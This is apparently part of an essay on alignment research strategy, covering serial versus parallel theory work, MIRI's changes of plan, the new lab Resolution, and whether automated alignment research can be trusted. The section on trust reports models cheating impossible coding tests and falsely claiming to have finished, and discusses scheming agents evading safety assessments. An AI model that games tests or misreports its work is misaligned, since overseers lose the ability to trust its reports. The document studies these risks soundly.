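| Memetics | No, but it needs a clear definition of a meme | No | Yes, in groups of AI agents |
| Return to philosophical foundations | No | No | Only by its effect on other research |
| Model of an agent that does philosophy | Yes | No | Partly, with language models |
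| Coalitional agency | Yes | No | Partly |
| Shard theory | No | No, but it assumes learning from rewards | Yes |
| Singular learning theory | No | In practice | Yes |
| Natural latents | No, but it needs probabilistic beliefs | No | Partly |
| Debate | No | In practice | Yes |
| Heuristic arguments | No | In current work | Yes, on small networks |

If agency has no general formal theory, coalitional agency would fail along with agent foundations. It is more vulnerable than MIRI's agenda in one respect, because it needs the same theory to work at every scale. A formal model of an agent that does philosophy would probably fail too, although developers could still train AI systems to do philosophy and judge the results. Biologists would keep what they had learned about cells but would have no good way to extend it to a superintelligence. Shard theory would lose little, since it does not need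 a definition that covers every agent.

If the only problem is that the expected utility maximiser is the wrong model, the work on cells becomes more attractive, and so does Ngo's programme, because he expects that model to fail. A funder who mainly doubts utility functions could treat either as a real alternative, while one who doubts that there is any theory of agency has more reason to look to debate, singular learning theory or heuristic arguments.

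Agent foundations might also fail because it takes too long. Coalitional agency, the bottom-up approach and both philosophical proposals are at an earlier stage, so they would probably take too long as well. This risk is smaller for shard theory and the programmes on neural networks, because researchers can use a partial result about how a network learns before they have a complete theory.

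## Short timelines, automated research and the division of effort

Agent foundations research could be on the right track but finish too late, and more money might not prevent this. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares distinguishes parallel research, which more people can speed up, from serial research, in which each step depends on the one before and takes calendar time whatever the budget.

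### Serial and parallel research

Soares illustrates the distinction with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Four more people could finish those in 25 years, and 4,000 would be no faster. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes all the parallel work.

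Soares thinks that work close to observing current systems is mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while work that depends on finding the right concepts is mostly serial. He thinks this partly because technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and the next generation learns enough from these to see what is wrong with them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join at the end. He considers agent foundations one of the more serial kinds of research and wants far more effort to go into it, but he is too pessimistic about it to want humanity to rely on it alone.

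Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. If one of Soares's 25-year pieces began with MIRI's 2014 agenda, it would not finish until 2039.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, while wartime engineers have made rapid progress by adding people. Another participant replied that those engineers knew what they were trying to build. In alignment, nobody yet knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but once somebody does, many engineers could help in parallel. A different commenter pointed out that theorists may need the results of parallel research to know which serial problem to work on. This seems right, and it means that a field can't simply do the slow work first, because a theorist might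 spend ten years on a concept that a few hundred experiments would have shown to be useless.

More people can also try more paths. Suppose that each path to a theory takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length in that range equally likely. A single researcher would take 30 years on average. With n researchers on separate paths, the first to finish takes 20 + 20/(n + 1) years on average, which is 24 years for 4 people and 21 years for 19, but adding researchers can never bring the time below 20 years. The thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks for ways around this kind of limit and acknowledges that the task could seem impossible.

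Years may also differ in value. A sceptical commenter replying to Soares suggests that the important period runs from when people understand the basic shape of AGI to when strong superintelligence arrives, and guesses that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. Pfau, a researcher at Resolution, writes that if the race to build AI had started later, "only MIRI and a handful of friends" would have been thinking about alignment in the meantime, so the extra years would have contained little research. This matters less for serial work, which may only be able to use a handful of people, but a great deal if theorists need to study advanced systems before they can find the right concepts.

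### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has twice given up on its main plan. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on these and said that MIRI's research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In a summary of the update, MIRI (2020) quotes Soares, then the executive director, as saying that the directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

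The directions that failed were the newer ones, and MIRI continued its older agent foundations programme. The public research from that year that MIRI found most interesting was Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, which describe ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alex Appel's approach to reasoning about worlds too complicated to model exactly. Both belong to agent foundations. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for better plans and gave smaller-scale support to both lines of research.

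The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives policy and communications a higher priority than research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes this change to MIRI having become more pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

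Lack of money does not explain either change. MIRI described its finances as good in December 2020. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) explained that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because donors had been generous in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had scaled back its research ambitions. An organisation with money but no research plan worth spending it on fits Soares's picture of a serial bottleneck. It also fits the simpler explanation that the plans were bad, and MIRI's history is not enough to tell which is right.

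MIRI's 2024 decision combined judgements about research and politics. Someone less hopeful than MIRI about an international halt could accept everything it says about the difficulty of alignment and still think it should have kept more people on research.

### Whether researchers drift towards easy problems

In December 2024 Wentworth published a postmortem of the alignment field. He compared the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, the field can go wrong without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Newcomers who pick easy problems get results, which attract funding and more newcomers, while people who work on harder problems have little to show and tend to leave. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical training of a physics postdoc, who might make progress on the hard problems.

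A small imbalance can produce this drift. Suppose 50 people work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year the first group shrinks by a fifth while the second grows by a fifth. After five years, about 16 people work on hard problems and 124 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 12%, even though nobody has argued that those problems matter less.

The mechanism Wentworth describes plausibly exists, but it doesn't follow that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Pfau values narrow research highly because it gives quick feedback. He grants that favouring narrow problems can distort a community's view of what is important, but thinks this is mainly a communication problem. That seems to understate the problem if the distortion also affects who gets hired.

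People who plan to hand alignment over to AI have a stronger answer. If the first AI systems capable of doing research will do most of the difficult work, people need only make those systems trustworthy, and experiments on current models are directly relevant to that. What Wentworth calls a drift would then be a sensible division of labour between people and AI. This answer depends on how likely automated research is to succeed.

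Some people who are building institutions share Wentworth's worry. Resolution thinks that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, nearly all of them purely empirical, and that a researcher who joined a company to do something different would feel pulled towards its urgent problems. Resolution expects to face the same pull. Gillen hopes that curiosity will protect his agent foundations team, because without it researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. But Ammann has observed that curiosity can also lead people away from the risks of AI, so it is at best a partial remedy.

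### Resolution

Resolution launched in 2026 as Sequent. Irving announced the new name two weeks later, after the founders discovered that a formal verification company had started using "Sequent" about a month before they did. The founding team came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

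The organisation expects that any of its bets could fail, and wants to run enough of them that one success would be valuable. It also expects work on each bet to help the others. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have about six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every week will have about 150. Working in one building shortens the wait between one person's result and another person's use of it, which is part of what makes serial research slow, though it doesn't make anybody think faster.

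To keep its research varied, Resolution has what it calls a federated structure. A handful of research directors will report to Irving, and each will choose the direction, culture and staff of their own division. The founders have not fixed the list of divisions, which will depend on the directors they hire.

Zollman's simulations suggest that having everyone work so closely together is risky, because it spreads bad verdicts faster as well as good ideas. Directors with autonomy could protect a programme that everyone else in the building has given up on, but this will be harder if they all depend on one chief scientist and one funder.

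Resolution currently depends on one funder. It has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grant consists of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups, and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to seek more funding from a mix of sources once it has shown that partly automated research works.

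The base grant alone would have funded MIRI for about 15 years at $7 million a year, which is within the range MIRI had projected for 2020. The comparison is a little misleading, because agent foundations is only one of Resolution's teams and much of the money will go to computing and other subjects. Money can fund parallel research immediately, but the serial part of agent foundations may not be able to use much of it.

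The agent foundations team consists of Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They work on concepts and trust, and are also looking for better foundations for game theory. They plan to hire experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Gillen doubts that the work will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and says the team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed the work up. He was worried that Resolution's research on automation might also make AI more capable and so leave less time. His best guess is that it won't, but he does not want anyone to treat the team's decision to join as an endorsement of everything else the organisation does.

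Ngo has a similar worry, since an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher would need much the same skills. By his account, he signed an offer to do agent foundations research at Resolution as a staff research scientist, and the organisation withdrew it after he told one of its leaders about a course on politics that he planned to run. He says the leaders feared that his public political opinions would make hiring harder, and that Irving told him equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision. Ngo credits Resolution with taking the search for deep theories of intelligence seriously, but can't recommend working there. This is only Ngo's account, and commenters on it disagreed. Some thought the concern about hiring was reasonable, while others thought an organisation that needs unusual ideas should have been more tolerant.

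The decision shows how much one employer's choices can matter in a small field, whoever is right about it. Ngo fears that Resolution could become the "rallying point" for principled alignment research while remaining a restrictive place to think. His own approach does not depend on Resolution, because he is already supporting research elsewhere. A larger danger is that a young theorist whose ideas fit none of Resolution's divisions will find nobody else to fund them. Resolution admits that it doesn't plan to train people who still need substantial mentoring, and that it may take mentors away from them by recruiting experienced staff. It says it may make grants to other groups and will encourage funders to support smaller ones.

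### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

An AI that thinks as well as a great mathematician and ten times as fast would cut the 25 years of serial theoretical work in Soares's toy model to two and a half, but a thousand copies that think at human speed would not shorten that work.

How much time AI saves a theorist depends on which parts of the work it can take over. Suppose a project would take ten years: four spent searching the literature, writing code and working out routine proofs, and six spent finding the right concepts. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take six years. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and also halves the time spent on concepts, the project takes 3.4 years.

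The same limits apply to making AI more capable. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the common assumption that doubling the number of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The essay still predicts that automated research will cause a technological explosion, but concludes that forecasters also need to know how quickly people learn to use many researchers at once. Its example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents so that one project can use more computing. If such coordination turns out to be hard, alignment theory will progress more slowly, and its deadline will arrive later, than the number of AI researchers alone would suggest.

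AI systems have recently become much better at proving theorems. For example, frontier models disproved a conjecture of Erdős that people had been unable to settle for decades. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

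But Erdős had already done what is hardest in agent foundations, which is to state a question so exactly that everyone could recognise an answer. Nobody has done this for "What is a goal?" or "When should one agent trust another?" Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove. They expect to begin with something closer to ordinary programming with AI, in which people and models gradually build up a large piece of work together, than to the full automation that settled the conjecture.

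In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, how far AI had got with this kind of research. One answer was probably Wentworth's, since its writer works with David Lorell. The writer reported that Lorell tried to hand work to language models at least once a day, and that they were most useful as a better search engine for known facts relevant to the project. Sometimes they could combine a few such facts to finish a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they had begun to speed up coding dramatically. On anything new they were almost always useless, and produced sentences whose words sounded relevant but made no sense together.

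Another user later asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, had changed this. The reply was that it was too early to tell. The new models were better at what the old ones already did fairly well, and the researchers were still testing them. This is one small team's experience, and it may already be out of date because companies are replacing their models every few months. Still, it suggests that as late as 2026, progress on stated problems had not yet brought equal progress on unstated ones.

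There are also signs that AI is contributing to new theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), from a project that Ngo mentored, treats a person's present and future selves as players who may fail to cooperate. It introduces new kinds of equilibrium based on variants of a standard principle, which tests whether a player could gain by departing from a plan once and then returning to it. The author says that AI assisted substantially with the mathematics. This work required choosing definitions as well as proving things about them, and a theorist who can test definitions faster will probably find a good one sooner. So even an AI that only proves theorems might shorten the serial part of the research by helping people quickly rule out unproductive definitions.

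How much automated proof shortens the search for good definitions depends on why most bad ones fail. Fast proofs will expose definitions that have absurd consequences. But if most bad definitions are consistent and miss the point, a person will still have to notice, which may take as long as it always has.

### Whether people could trust the results

Faster alignment research is of little use if people can't tell whether it is good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince its users that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI that did the research was not trying to deceive them. Irving and Pfau, two of the people betting on automation, co-wrote the paper, which is one of the main warnings against it.

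One proposal involves a chain of increasingly capable agents. People first confirm that the initial agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden aim. It then helps them study the second agent and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the second agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, people deploy the second agent, which helps to assess the third. An error in one assessment can undermine all the later ones. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of being sound throughout.

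Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people agree about which pictures show a bus, even though nobody can give an exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think alignment involves many of these, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

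Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones that reviewers miss. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 5 obvious and 50 subtle errors remain. The research has improved, but reviewers would miss 91% of the remaining errors. Reviewers who rarely find errors may also check less carefully.

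AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models also fail in cruder ways. On coding tasks that developers had made impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch, and impossible tasks create an unusually strong incentive to mislead, but the results show that a model can produce misleading work without a long-term plan.

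Even flawless papers can mislead people who combine their results badly. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that an agent is scheming and reads ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, those odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters, and there is still a 20% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, a hundred times higher.

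Pfau thinks that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If a single model or a few closely related ones did all the research, they might make the same mistakes everywhere. He adds that it is impossible to separate the fuzzy judgements and check only those, because a model makes dozens of them during a single programming task, about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Irving sees a weakness in humans too, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

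Theory might help here even if it is incomplete. Resolution's founders expect theory and experiments to screen out different kinds of false progress, and claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Bowkis and colleagues note that a safety assessment is easier to put together if it rests on fewer pieces of evidence. One theorem that covers a whole class of systems could replace many overlapping experiments. Its assumptions would also be explicit, so reviewers could see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

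A theorem can still mislead people if its definitions are wrong. An AI might prove that a system never deceives anyone, with deception defined as asserting something the system believes to be false. A computer could check every line of the proof, but a system that misleads people by choosing which truths to tell them would still count as never deceiving anyone. Formal proof helps by splitting a large fuzzy task into a precise one and a smaller fuzzy one. The smaller fuzzy task is judging whether the definition captures what people care about, which is what agent foundations has always been about. People who have spent years finding out why attractive definitions of agency fail are probably better prepared for this task than anybody else, and no amount of computing could train such people quickly.

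Wentworth's worry about easy problems also applies to automated research. An AI rewarded for raising a score will raise it, and if the AI also invents the score, any flaw in it will spread to all the work that uses it. Human researchers take years to drift towards what they can measure, but thousands of agents could do so in weeks. This weakens the argument that people can leave the hard problems to AI. To hand over a problem, people need to be able to recognise a solution, and nobody can yet do this reliably for the hardest problems. Debate and other oversight methods may help, although Bowkis and colleagues think that existing versions do not deal well with evidence whose errors are correlated.

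### Making time and using it

The most direct response to short timelines is to slow AI development, which MIRI, Gillen and Irving all favour. Irving thinks fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed to it, though he considers such an agreement hard to get. He also says the heads of AI companies only want to hear about steps they would take together.

Delaying AI and developing a theory of agency are more valuable together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world will have enough time for such a theory, and a 30% chance that researchers will find a useful one if it does. The chance of both is 6%. A political campaign that raised the first figure to 25% would raise the chance of both to 7.5%, while a research effort that raised the second to 35% would raise it to 7%. On these made-up numbers the campaign helps more, which matches Gillen's ranking. But if nobody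 were working on the theory, the campaign would not raise this chance, and the case for it would depend on the time it gave other kinds of alignment research.

Researchers also cannot safely wait for a pause before they begin. If governments agreed to one in three years, a team that had kept working would be three years further along and have people who could teach others, while a team that had disbanded would have to start again, possibly without the people who knew most.

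If no pause comes and Irving's forecast is right, a complete theory will arrive too late, unless AI can speed up the search for concepts as well as proofs. Theorists might then do more good by taking Wyeth's advice and working on particular questions that bear on safety. Resolution hopes to apply some of the deep ideas in agent foundations to language models long before anyone completes the theories behind them. This would move people away from problems that take a long time to solve. Wentworth complains about this drift, though short timelines would be a better reason for it.

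The field does not have to move everyone to faster work. In Soares's toy model, the serial work occupies 4 people out of 184, because a fifth would not make it any faster. Real researchers do not know in advance which four people have the right idea, so a sensible funder would support several times that number. Even so, this research is cheap for the same reason it is slow, which is that it can't be split among many people. A field with $160 million to spend on faster work can afford to fund a few dozen people on serial work.
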